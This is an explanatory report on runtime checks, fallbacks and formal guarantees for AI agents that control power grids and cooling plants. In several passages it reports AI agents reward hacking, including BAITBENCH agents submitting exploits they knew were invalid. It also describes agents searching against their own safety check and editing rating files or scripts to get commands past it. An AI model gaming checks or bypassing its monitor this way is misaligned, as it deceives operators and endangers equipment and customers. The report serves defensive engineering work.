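*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes the first Learning to Run a Power Network competition, in which agents could simulate an action before choosing it. One of the most successful agents relied heavily on this function, while another never used it during the tests. The organizers studied how the best agents behaved and reported no exploits. But they scored the agents in the same kind of simulator used for training, so a policy that exploited a simulator error would have earned a good score.

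*Imitation Game* (2024) comes somewhat closer to exploitation. Its agent controls voltage on a simulated grid and uses an internal model to estimate the reward of each action. The model usually overestimates the reward because some actions break the grid's operating rules. The agent's plans are therefore inaccurate, but the paper doesn't report that the agent learned to seek out the errors.

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had applied it in a real one. In one that did, the agent trained in a simulator calibrated with measured data. Over a two-month cooling season, it controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. At least some of what the agent learned in the simulator was evidently true of the building too.

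Language-model agents give more reason for concern. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that would raise their scores without solving the task. The graders judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this share by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted exploits they had recognized as invalid. The tasks were artificial and unrelated to infrastructure, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often a grid agent would do the same. But the small effect of the prompts suggests that telling an agent not to exploit a simulator is a poor substitute for a runtime check.

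### When an agent searches against its own check

A network twin is also a simulator, and its errors make some dangerous actions look safe. An agent can find those actions by training against the twin, as it may when it trains with a shield, or by trying actions during operation until one passes the twin's check.

Retries alone can make a fairly good check unreliable. In Rafy's test with load errors of up to 20%, TwinGridShield let through 5.63% of unsafe actions. If an agent submitted ten unsafe actions, and each had that chance of passing independently of the others, the probability that at least one would pass is

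1 − (1 − 0.0563)¹⁰ ≈ 44%.

Variations on one action aren't really independent, so the risk is lower if they all fail for the same reason. But if the check returns how far each action exceeded a limit, the agent can keep adjusting until one just passes, and the risk may be much higher.

The agent can also find and exploit quirks much faster in a twin than in the grid itself. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* points out that physical systems respond slowly compared with computers, which limits how quickly an agent can do this. With a twin that responds in half a millisecond, the agent could test 600,000 actions in the five minutes between two decisions.

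An agent can exploit errors in the twin even if it is only trying to run the grid cheaply. Suppose 20 lines can each carry another 100 megawatts, but the twin's figures for this spare capacity have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. An agent that looks for the most spare capacity will pick the line that the twin overestimates most, by about 9 megawatts on average. A safety margin of 5 megawatts would be enough for 84% of lines chosen at random. But if the agent loads its chosen line up to the permitted limit, the margin will be too small about 97% of the time.

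Margins therefore have to be based on the actions the agent actually proposes. Engineers can measure how often an optimizing agent would get an unsafe action past the check by letting it optimize against the digital twin, then testing the actions it rates highest in a more accurate model that it has never used.

The same separation helps during operation, for example if the agent plans with DC power flow and the check uses AC. But it can't remove errors in data that both models share, such as a line rating that is too high.

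Independent tests can also reveal that a score has become misleading. In *Evolutionary Algorithm-Guided LLMs for Physics-Informed Neural Network Design* (2026), a language model helped search for neural networks that solve a physics equation. The network with the lowest prediction error had a substantially larger residual in the equation. The experiment covered only one equation and two runs, but it shows why low prediction error shouldn't be the only test of whether a model is consistent with the physics.

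Another defence is to restrict the designs an agent can test. In *AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026), a language model plans a building's energy supply by selecting and sizing equipment from eight known technologies, such as solar panels, batteries and heat pumps. Before each simulation, a separate script blocks designs that have values outside the permitted range or no source of heat. A second script decides whether to keep the result. These rules can't correct an error in the simulator, but they give the agent fewer chances to find one through an unusual design. They work only if the agent can't edit the scripts or the simulator.

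Engineers can similarly restrict a grid agent to switching plans they have already studied. But the agent then can't find good new plans, and finding them is one of the main reasons to use an agent for topology control.

Operators can also look for exploitation in their own records by comparing the twin's predictions with the measured flows after each action. Suppose the predictions have a random error of 3 megawatts and are right on average when human operators choose the actions. If the flows after 100 of the agent's actions average 1 megawatt higher than predicted, the difference is more than three standard errors from zero. The agent is then probably choosing actions that the twin makes look safer than they are, and the operator should correct the twin before letting the agent continue.

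## Protection, fallback and human control in working plants

If an agent's dangerous action passes its check, the plant still has its own automatic protection. Engineers installed it to handle lightning, worn-out equipment and human mistakes, and it works the same way when an agent makes the mistake.

### Relays, load shedding and interlocks

A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker if the reading crosses a threshold. Many relays tolerate a small excess for longer than a large one. A widely used setting for overcurrent relays is

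t = M · 0.14 / ((I / I_s)^0.02 − 1),

where t is the delay in seconds, I is the measured current, I_s is the current at which the relay starts timing, and M is a multiplier that the engineer chooses. If M is 0.1, the relay trips after 3.8 seconds at 1.2 times I_s, after 1 second at twice I_s, and after 0.3 seconds at ten times I_s. Relays closer to the power source usually have a larger M, so the one nearest the fault trips first and as few customers as possible lose their supply.

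Load shedding protects the grid as a whole. When the frequency falls too far, relays disconnect groups of customers in steps until consumption matches the remaining generation. Suppose a grid with 20 gigawatts of load suddenly loses 2 gigawatts of generation and has no reserve. If relays disconnect 5% of the load at 49 hertz and another 5% at 48.8 hertz, load matches generation again and the other 90% of the load stays supplied.

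An interlock blocks a command unless some condition holds. For example, an isolator is a switch that can't safely interrupt a current, so an interlock keeps it locked while the circuit breaker on the same line is closed. Interlocks are the part of conventional protection that most resembles a runtime check, because they act before the equipment moves. But the condition is fixed and local, so an interlock can't calculate whether opening a breaker will overload a line 50 kilometres away.

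Process plants also have safety-instrumented systems, which bring the plant to a safe state when a reading becomes dangerous. For example, a float switch near the top of a tank could close a second inlet valve, whatever level the control system reports.

### Why protection has its own sensors and logic

A safety system that shares parts with the control system can fail at the same time as the control system. Suppose a tank's control system lets the level rise dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred. If the two fail independently, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose both read the same level gauge, and a stuck gauge causes 5% of the control system's failures. The safety system can't respond in those cases, so the tank overflows about once in 170 years.

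Most of the checks in the earlier sections use the same state estimate as the agent, so they can't replace relays and float switches. Those devices need no state estimate, network model or knowledge of what the agent intended.

A check on an agent acts earlier than a relay, when the remedy can be as simple as choosing another command. A relay acts only after the current or voltage is wrong, and it can only disconnect equipment, which may cut off customers' supply. An operator should therefore treat a relay trip after an approved command as a failure of the check, even if nothing was damaged. The agent also shouldn't be able to change relay settings, because one wrong setting would remove the last protection against the agent's errors.

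### Cooling systems under automatic control

The best-documented cases of learning agents with direct control of large equipment come from cooling. In 2016 Google began using a system that recommended settings for its data centres' cooling plants. Operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so the company let the system act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes, software in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The software discards actions it has low confidence in and checks the best of the rest against safety limits the operators have set. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can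 return the plant to its conventional rules at any time.

Google reports that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below after nine months. Because the baseline is historical, differences in weather or equipment could explain part of the improvement. The limits were deliberately narrow, which Google says reduced the savings.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) measured the savings more carefully in a later experiment. It tested an agent called BCOOLER at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER chose settings for chillers, pumps and cooling towers. The building-equipment company Trane supplied the existing controllers.

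1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all of which satisfied 59 constraints on the actions themselves. For example, a chiller's target temperature had to be between 40 and 52 °F.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination, along with 24 measured quantities that had limits, such as water temperatures.
3. It discarded any combination for which μ + σ > u, where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread among the ten networks, and u is the limit.
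4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it tried a promising but less certain one, to learn more about the plant.
5. The building's management system ran its own safety checks and could change the action before passing it to the equipment.

The agent could guarantee the 59 constraints because they concerned only its own settings. The other 24 depended on predictions, with a margin of only one σ. Even if the prediction errors were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a combination of settings exactly at the cut-off would break the limit 16% of the time. The team accepted occasional small violations, which is reasonable for a comfort limit but wouldn't be for a line rating.

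The building's conventional controller was in charge by default. It took over automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or couldn't find any permitted action. Google's team or Trane could also switch the agent off if they were uncomfortable with its choices. A manual shutdown was latched, so the agent couldn't take control again until Trane flipped a switch.

The agent and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site, and the team compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. Both controllers broke some limits, and the agent kept within them about as often as the conventional controller. The trials are good evidence that an agent can save energy behind several layers of checks. They don't show how much each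 layer contributed, because the team had no time to test the layers separately and neither Luo and colleagues nor Google reports how many actions the local checks rejected.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts BCOOLER as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the published evidence could also describe a controller that only predicts and optimizes. Luo and colleagues, however, call BCOOLER's method similar to the one used in the data centres. Whether a controller uses reinforcement learning makes little difference to the checks, which test the proposed settings regardless of how the software found them. Newer systems such as Swissgrid's Autopilot and K-water's dosing control also act on real equipment, but they choose among far fewer actions.

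### How hard it was to write down the limits

Building managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every constraint in mathematical form. Some of the constraints that Luo and colleagues collected contradicted each other, so sometimes no action satisfied them all. Others were stricter than necessary, which the team discovered when the conventional controller did things that the agent was forbidden to do. The team then worked with Trane to relax those constraints. Before giving an agent any control, a grid operator could similarly run the check on past decisions by experienced staff and examine every one that it would have blocked.

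The data also had errors that would make even a good check fail. Some sensors were stuck or gave physically impossible readings, and some used different units from their limits. An upper limit of 45 °F is useless if the sensor reports in Celsius and the check doesn't convert the units, because a reading of 7 °C is almost at the limit but looks far below it.

Another case shows why independent sensors matter. One limit required the water in the main supply pipe to stay at or below 45 °F. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so the agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, and the pipe sensor then read 45 °F. If the chiller's sensor was the faulty one, this was a clever way to save energy. But if the pipe's sensor was reading 2 °F too low, the water was actually at 47 °F even though every check passed. The agent had no incentive to find out which sensor was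 right, but a third thermometer would have shown it.

### What should happen after a refusal

When a check refuses an action, a fallback has to take over control of the plant, even if it only keeps the present settings. Doing nothing is safe for a few minutes in a cooling plant, because a building warms up slowly, but it may be the worst choice on an overloaded power line.

The time available depends on how fast the line heats up. If its temperature is T₀ at the start and would eventually settle at T_∞, it reaches the permitted maximum T_max after

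t = τ · ln( (T_∞ − T₀) / (T_∞ − T_max) ),

where τ describes how slowly the line responds. Suppose the line is at 60 °C, the maximum is 80 °C and τ is 15 minutes. An overload that would heat the line to 100 °C leaves 10.4 minutes. A heavier one that would heat it to 140 °C leaves only 4.3.

Suppose the check rejects the agent's switching plan and alerts an operator, who needs one minute to notice the alarm, five to study the grid and two to carry out a different plan. This is fast enough if the line stays within its limit for those eight minutes. In a more severe case, the line passes its limit while the operator is still studying the grid, and a relay may disconnect it. The check therefore needs to estimate how soon the line will reach its limit before deciding where to send the case.

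A trusted controller can respond within seconds if someone has prepared the response in advance. Many grids already have automatic schemes that cut a power station's output as soon as a particular line trips. Such a scheme covers only the situations that its designers studied, whereas an operator can deal with new ones. The controller that takes over also has to start from the state in which the agent left the plant. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after every handover from their comparison because the previous controller's decisions could still affect the results. On a power grid, a backup controller may likewise inherit lines that the agent has opened or reserves that it has used up.

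A simple way to choose is to simulate every available option, including doing nothing, and pick the one that keeps the plant within its limits longest. If every option breaks a limit, the check should prefer the one with the least harmful violation.

Operators can also handle only a limited number of cases. An agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Suppose 1% of its proposals are unsafe and the check has the error rates Xia measured with honest data, approving 3% of unsafe requests and refusing 3% of safe ones. It would refuse about 11 proposals a day, 8 or 9 of them safe. An operator who finds that three out of four alarms are false may start to approve refused proposals without looking closely. False alarms should be rarer in ordinary operation, but the company running the plant needs to measure the rate before relying on people as the fallback.

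### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 after a series of automatic disconnections that happened too fast for anyone to stop. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of weaknesses in voltage control and protection. Specialists from unaffected grid operators led the panel. The blackout is a good example of what a runtime check and its fallback would have to cope with, although AI was not among the causes.

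The main problem was too much reactive power. A high-voltage line both produces and absorbs it. For each phase, the surplus is roughly

Q = B · v² − X · I²,

where v is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are properties of the line. When the current falls, the line absorbs less and the surplus grows, which raises the voltage. The higher voltage then makes the line produce still more.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage swung across the grid in two episodes. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which reduced the current on each line. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage had been low during the swings. These measures left the grid prone to high voltage. The table combines the panel's timeline with details from POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

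| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points, and large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, which disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, which disconnects 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces start to trip, which disconnects another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
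| 12:33:21 | Relays open the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the Iberian grid collapses |

Many renewable plants were absorbing reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If plants absorb 20 megavars for every 100 megawatts they produce, reducing their output by 500 megawatts removes 100 megavars of absorption when the grid needs more of it. At the same ratio, the three groups of trips, which disconnected 2,010 megawatts, would remove about another 400 megavars. Each trip therefore raised the voltage and made the next one more likely.

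The relays were meant to protect equipment from high voltage, but by disconnecting plants they raised the voltage on the rest of the grid. Some also tripped too early. POWER Magazine reports that the panel found some relays set to trip below the required voltage, and others with no delay to let a brief spike pass. According to Modern Power Systems, the Granada transformer tripped on its 220-kilovolt side while the 400-kilovolt grid beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, within even the stricter 420-kilovolt limit used in most of Europe.

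Load shedding started at 12:33:19 and worked as designed, but it is meant to correct a shortage of generation and couldn't stop a collapse driven by high voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the current on the lines, which by the equation above tends to raise the voltage further.

The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning machines would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, likewise rejects the claims that the cause was too much renewable energy or too little inertia.

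To detect the danger in a grid like this one, a runtime check would have needed the AC equations, since a DC model leaves out voltages. It would also have needed the voltages at which relays actually trip, because Spain allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts in some conditions, while some generators were required to stay connected only up to that voltage. Finally, it would have had to simulate the consequences of a trip, which a check can do by removing all the equipment whose relays would operate in the predicted state, solving the equations again, and repeating until nothing else trips. Rooftop solar panels would still have been hard to include, since grid operators mostly can't monitor them and many seem to have tripped as well.

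The blackout also shows the limits of human fallback. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to switch the rest by hand and ran out of time, with only 22 seconds between the Granada trip and the loss of step with the rest of Europe. The panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically. A simple local controller like this would be a better fallback for a grid agent than a call to the control room, at least for voltage.

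Disconnecting everything and starting again isn't a safe fallback for a grid either. Parts of Spain were without power for up to 16 hours. Several regions tried to restart the grid on their own but failed, and had to wait for power from their neighbours.

### Making the check the only path to the equipment

Rafy's proof assumes that the agent can't bypass the check. Operators have to ensure this through the design of the network and control software.

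The basic measure is to withhold the equipment's credentials from the agent, as TwinGridShield does. The check can also sign each command it releases, and the local controller can reject any command without a valid signature. The signed message should include an expiry time and the breaker positions that the check relied on. If a relay opens another line three seconds after the check approves a switching command, the local controller can detect that the breaker positions no longer match and discard the command, which might now cause an overload.

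Indirect ways around the check are easier to miss. A language-model agent that can run engineering software may be able to edit the file that contains the line ratings so that its next command passes the check. It may also be able to change a target in another program with its own access to the equipment. Suppliers often have remote connections for maintenance, and an agent running on a supplier's server might share them. The check therefore has to cover every program whose output can move equipment, and the agent must have no permission to change the network twin, the limits or the check itself. A tester can verify this by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to operate a disconnected breaker directly.

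CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies from seven countries, recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting inbound access. This works well for an agent that only advises, but one that acts needs some inbound access. One solution is Google's design, in which the cloud software can only send proposals to a local control system that tests them again.

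If the check crashes, the local controller should stop accepting the agent's commands and start the fallback. Letting commands through while the check restarts would leave the plant unprotected when something has already gone wrong.

### Official guidance and binding rules

The guidance from CISA and its partners is the most specific official advice on AI in industrial control, though it is voluntary. It recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and keeping a way to return every AI-run process to conventional automation or manual operation. It advises operators to set thresholds in advance for making that switch, such as a drop in the quality of the AI system's outputs. It also advises keeping separate logs of what the AI system did and training staff to compare its outputs with other sensors. The agencies consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for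 making safety decisions. Under this advice, GridMind and similar systems could still propose actions, but a language model shouldn't decide whether a switching action is safe.

The advice on human control fits slow processes best. The agencies warn that trouble from an AI system with direct control can escalate before operators notice it. Requiring approval for each action prevents that, but as the heating example shows, approval can come too late. For a fast process, people have to approve the limits and the fallback before the agent starts work.

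The US standards agency NIST gives broader security advice in its guide to operational technology, SP 800-82. It recommends dividing networks into zones, restricting access, and designing systems to degrade gracefully, from full automation to more operator involvement and finally to manual control. The guide is voluntary for private operators unless a contract or another rule requires them to follow it. It doesn't set a physical test that an agent's commands must pass.

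The closest thing to a standard for the check itself is ASTM F3269, from aviation. It describes an arrangement like Simplex for complex software that engineers can't fully verify. The monitor, the backup and the switch need a level of assurance that matches the hazard. It is a voluntary industry standard, though an aviation authority can accept it as a way to meet binding rules. A grid or water company could adopt the same architecture, but the standard doesn't require it to.

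Binding rules for power grids mostly cover conventional protection and access. For example, European law requires grid operators to have load-shedding plans, but the expert panel's recommendations after the Iberian blackout are voluntary. In the United States, owners and operators of the main grid must follow the security standards of NERC, the North American reliability organization. One of these, CIP-004-7, governs who may access important control systems and sensitive information about them.

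US regulators have begun to look at AI under that standard. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* summarizes an October 2026 report by staff of the energy regulator FERC. The staff found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the security standards cover. Companies generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access. Access rules alone can't stop a permitted command that would overload a line.

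The grid rules that NERC and the grid operator PJM proposed in November 2026 have a different purpose. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) describes them as requirements for computing centres, which the grid must supply with power.

The FERC audits also found that some companies controlled several operators' power plants from a single point. Each operator had rated its own plants as low impact, which brings lighter security requirements, but together the plants met the criteria for medium impact. An agent that runs dozens of small solar parks would raise the same problem, because one bad command could disconnect them all at once.

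## What a guarantee about a check does and does not cover

Several of the checks described so far come with a proof that no approved action will break a limit. Each proof rests on an assumption about how well the check's model matches the plant. An exact guarantee assumes the model is right, a robust guarantee assumes the model's error stays within a stated bound, and a statistical guarantee assumes future days resemble the days used for calibration. Before relying on a proof, an operator needs to know what evidence would show that its assumption has failed.

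### Exact, robust and statistical guarantees

Suppose a check must keep the flow f on a line at or below its rating F of 110 megawatts, and the network twin predicts a flow of f̂. An exact guarantee assumes that f equals f̂, so the check can approve any action with a predicted flow of up to 110 megawatts. Rafy's release proof gives this kind of guarantee. A single meter reading can disprove the assumption if it differs from the prediction by more than the meter's error.

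By that standard the assumption fails on every real grid. The proof is still useful because it shows that, if the code is correct and the agent can't bypass the check, only a fault in the twin or in the list of limits can let a violation through. Rafy names four such faults: unmodelled dynamics, incorrect measurements, outdated switch positions and missing operating constraints. A missing constraint is especially hard to notice, because the twin can predict every flow correctly and every listed limit can hold. The first evidence might be a transformer broken by an action that the check approved.

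A robust guarantee assumes that |f − f̂| ≤ ε. The check approves an action only if f̂ ≤ F − ε, and then

f ≤ f̂ + ε ≤ F.

A single error larger than ε disproves the assumption, but a long run without one is weaker evidence than it looks. If an operator checks 1,000 independent actions against meter readings and finds no error above ε, the true rate of such errors could still be about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For an agent that makes 288 decisions a day, that would be almost one such error a day. A bound is more convincing if it comes from a physical limit of the equipment, such as the most water that a fully open valve can pass.

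A statistical guarantee needs no hard bound. The operator might collect the errors from 99 past actions, sort them and use the 95th smallest as the margin m. If the next error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order in which they occur carries no information, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. Therefore

P(f − f̂ ≤ m) ≥ 0.95,

whatever the distribution of the errors. Bahi and Masrur use this kind of argument for GridAnchor's false alarms and its repair margin. The 95% is an average over all conditions, though. If a tenth of all actions fall in heat waves, the margin could be large enough for 99% of the other actions and for only 59% of those in the heat.

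One error above the margin doesn't disprove a statistical guarantee that allows one in 20, so the operator has to count them. If the rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, it takes about 170 actions before the expected count is three standard deviations above the permitted count. GridAnchor repaired an action at 6.4% of its 15-minute steps, so 170 repairs would take about four weeks. A new solar park, a rebuilt substation or a retrained agent can break exchangeability on a known date, and the operator can recalibrate then instead of waiting for the count.

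You can't tell from the size of a margin which guarantee it supports. If the twin's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 megawatts, a margin of 5 megawatts is enough about 95% of the time. The same 5 megawatts presented as a robust bound would fail about once in 20 actions. A margin of 12 megawatts would be too small only about once in 30,000 actions, but it would lower the highest predicted flow the check can approve from 105 to 98 megawatts.

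### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even with a perfect model, a runtime check can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a policy. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far and the one about to happen. It therefore has to reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps, and it can't allow a violation because later steps might correct it.

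Schneider proved that every policy such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, a rule that some bad thing never happens. Let Γ be the set of permitted executions, σ an execution and σ[..i] its first i steps. Γ is a safety property if, for every σ outside Γ,

there is an i such that σ[..i]τ is outside Γ for every continuation τ.

A monitor can enforce a rule only if each violation has a point after which nothing can repair it. "Never open one of two parallel lines while each carries 70 megawatts" meets this condition, since the violation is complete once the line opens. "Reconnect every district eventually" doesn't, because however long a district has been without power, the agent could still reconnect it later, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering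 the service, but it can't force the seller to act.

Adding a deadline can turn a requirement into a safety property without making it enforceable. "Reconnect every district within two hours" is a safety property because the violation is complete once the two hours are up. But a monitor can't keep the deadline from passing, and halting the agent doesn't reconnect anyone. Only safety properties can be enforced, and this example shows that some of them can't be.

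*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) defines precisely which rules a monitor can enforce by separating actions it can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks and faults. In one example, a rule forbids logging in for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by refusing logins until that time has passed. Another rule requires delivery within three time units of a request. A monitor can't enforce this one because the violation happens when the clock passes the deadline, which the monitor can't prevent. If a finite-state machine can express a rule, a program can determine in advance whether a monitor can enforce it, though the calculation may be slow.

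A program that has stopped does no further harm, so Schneider could show that several monitors in a row enforce all their policies together. A plant keeps running when its agent stops, so it needs a monitor that can also act. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which concerns the small computers that run pumps and valves, describes monitors that can halt a program, suppress its actions or insert new ones. These monitors can enforce some rules that require a good thing to happen. If their memory is finite, they can enforce such a rule only when the system can't keep cycling without passing through a state that satisfies it. A guarantee that something good will happen also always depends on the equipment. For example, a backup controller could send the command to reconnect a district after 110 minutes if the agent hasn't done so, but the command won't restore the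 supply if a storm has brought down the line.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending such proofs from single commands to whole AI systems, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. TwinGridShield has a small version of all three, with the network twin as the world model, the list of limits as the specification and the release rule as the verifier. It tests one command at a time, whereas guaranteed safe AI would also prove properties of an AI system's behaviour in every state that the model allows.

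Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that develops these ideas. One form of specification that Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), suggests is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Written as a difference, this could be

P(harm | action) − P(harm | no action) ≤ δ.

Comparing an action with doing nothing matters when the grid is already at risk of a blackout. If doing nothing carries a 10% risk and a switching action reduces it to 4%, the action passes even with δ set to zero. A fixed cap of 1% would rule out both the action and doing nothing.

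The proof is a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as the barrier functions used in safety filters. Ammann thinks people may not be able to write down a proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. Instead, developers could train a second network to act as the certificate and check it with a small, trusted program. The result could then be reliable even if the AI that produced the certificate was not, as long as the checker, the model and the specification were right.

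*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this family of methods among its priorities but notes that sound mathematical abstractions of physical laws are still hard to construct.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's programme came closer than most to testing these ideas on infrastructure. It originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI that would understand the consequences of another agent's actions and keep that agent within agreed limits. ARIA's call for applications listed energy networks, telecommunications and clinical trials. In April 2025, nine British teams received funding for this strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

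The plan changed within a year. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the strand meant to develop the gatekeeper's machine learning and moved its £18 million to mathematical tools. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that November that it would probably have selected none of the applicants, because it now expected many of the same capabilities to arrive soon without its help. It later dropped the planned second funding call for physical applications and shifted its focus to cybersecurity, where eight projects are sharing £22 million. The earlier application projects may run to their scheduled end.

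Ammann says the programme changed direction because frontier AI advanced faster than the programme had expected and because international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers became less likely. Neither reason implies that the method failed on a power grid, but the change means that a large test on one is further away. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still lists grid balancing as a possible demonstration, and the new plan mentions water and wastewater operations among possible later uses. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year.

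As of December 2026, ARIA had reported no results from a working grid or water plant. The physical project it describes in most detail is about drug supply chains. The project's team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and is now working with companies on tools.

The best precedent Ammann cites is a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In it, verified software components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers, even on a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that engineers could verify the software of a runtime check. The proof would show that the software correctly compares a predicted flow with a line rating, but not that someone had entered the right rating.

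### Whether the model and specification can be good enough

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem rather than solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to work directly on threat modelling, asking what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

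In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that a good enough model exists for most of the threats that matter. Proofs work on complete sets of rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to one for real situations. Dickson therefore recommends extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

Engineered plants are well suited to this kind of guarantee. A water company can bound the level in a tank without a complete theory of physics. As with the shield for the hot-water tank, the model only has to include everything the tank might do, and the pipes limit how much can flow in or out. No comparable limit exists for how an AI system might influence a person. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, asks how anyone could build such an all-inclusive model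 of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The commenter adds that if the answer is to use AI only where proofs are possible, supporters should estimate how much valuable work that leaves.

The restriction is acceptable for a check on a grid agent because the check has a narrow job. The check also has better inputs than many AI systems. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the view that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model that machine learning builds from perception, as in a self-driving car. A grid's state estimate comes mostly from meters and circuit equations, and operators can test it for contradictions.

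Ammann also proposes testing the model during operation by comparing its predictions with incoming observations. A large mismatch could trigger the fallback. This addresses part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because the test can reveal that the model is wrong. However, the test works only for measured quantities, and it can detect a mismatch too late when a failure is fast.

Even the favourable case has caused trouble in practice. In the experiments and incidents described earlier, a wrong phase label defeated an accurate network model, and relays in Spain tripped at voltages that a check using the official limits would have allowed. It seems reasonable to expect a useful guarantee for named limits on well-metered equipment, but a guarantee against any harm on the grid is much further off.

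Specifications are harder to test than models, because no instrument can measure what people meant. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" includes every way to send one. Likewise, a rule that only forbids an agent from opening a district's breaker would still let it cut off the district by lowering the voltage until equipment trips, or by never restoring power after a fault.

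Language models can help write specifications, but those specifications may still not capture the intended meaning. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a case study by Ramani and colleagues in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but it was unclear whether they had the right meaning. If a rule is badly translated, a verifier can correctly prove that a plan satisfies it even though the plan may be unsafe. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that some properties people care about typically have no mathematical form.

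### Two plans that satisfy every limit

Suppose a power station fails on a winter evening and leaves the grid 40 megawatts short for three hours. An agent can disconnect a poorer district or a richer one, each of which uses 40 megawatts. Both plans pass a physical check, because under either one every line stays below its rating, every voltage stays within its allowed range and the remaining supply matches the remaining demand.

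The agent's task is to minimize the cost of lost supply. In its data, that cost is £4 per kilowatt-hour in the poorer district and £9 in the richer one, because people with more money say they would pay more to avoid an outage. Three hours without power therefore count as £480,000 in the poorer district and £1.08 million in the richer one, so the agent cuts off the poorer district. If the same shortage occurs ten times in a year, it makes the same choice each time, and residents there lose 30 hours of supply while those in the richer district lose none. Every physical law holds and the fault is in the objective, as with the evolved circuit that worked as a radio.

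The company can add an operating rule to the check. For example, the agent may not choose a district for an outage if that would put the district's total more than three hours above the other's. The agent then has to alternate, and each district loses 15 hours. By the agent's measure, the year's outages now cost £7.8 million instead of £4.8 million. Physics can't determine whether equal treatment is worth £3 million, or whether willingness to pay was a fair measure.

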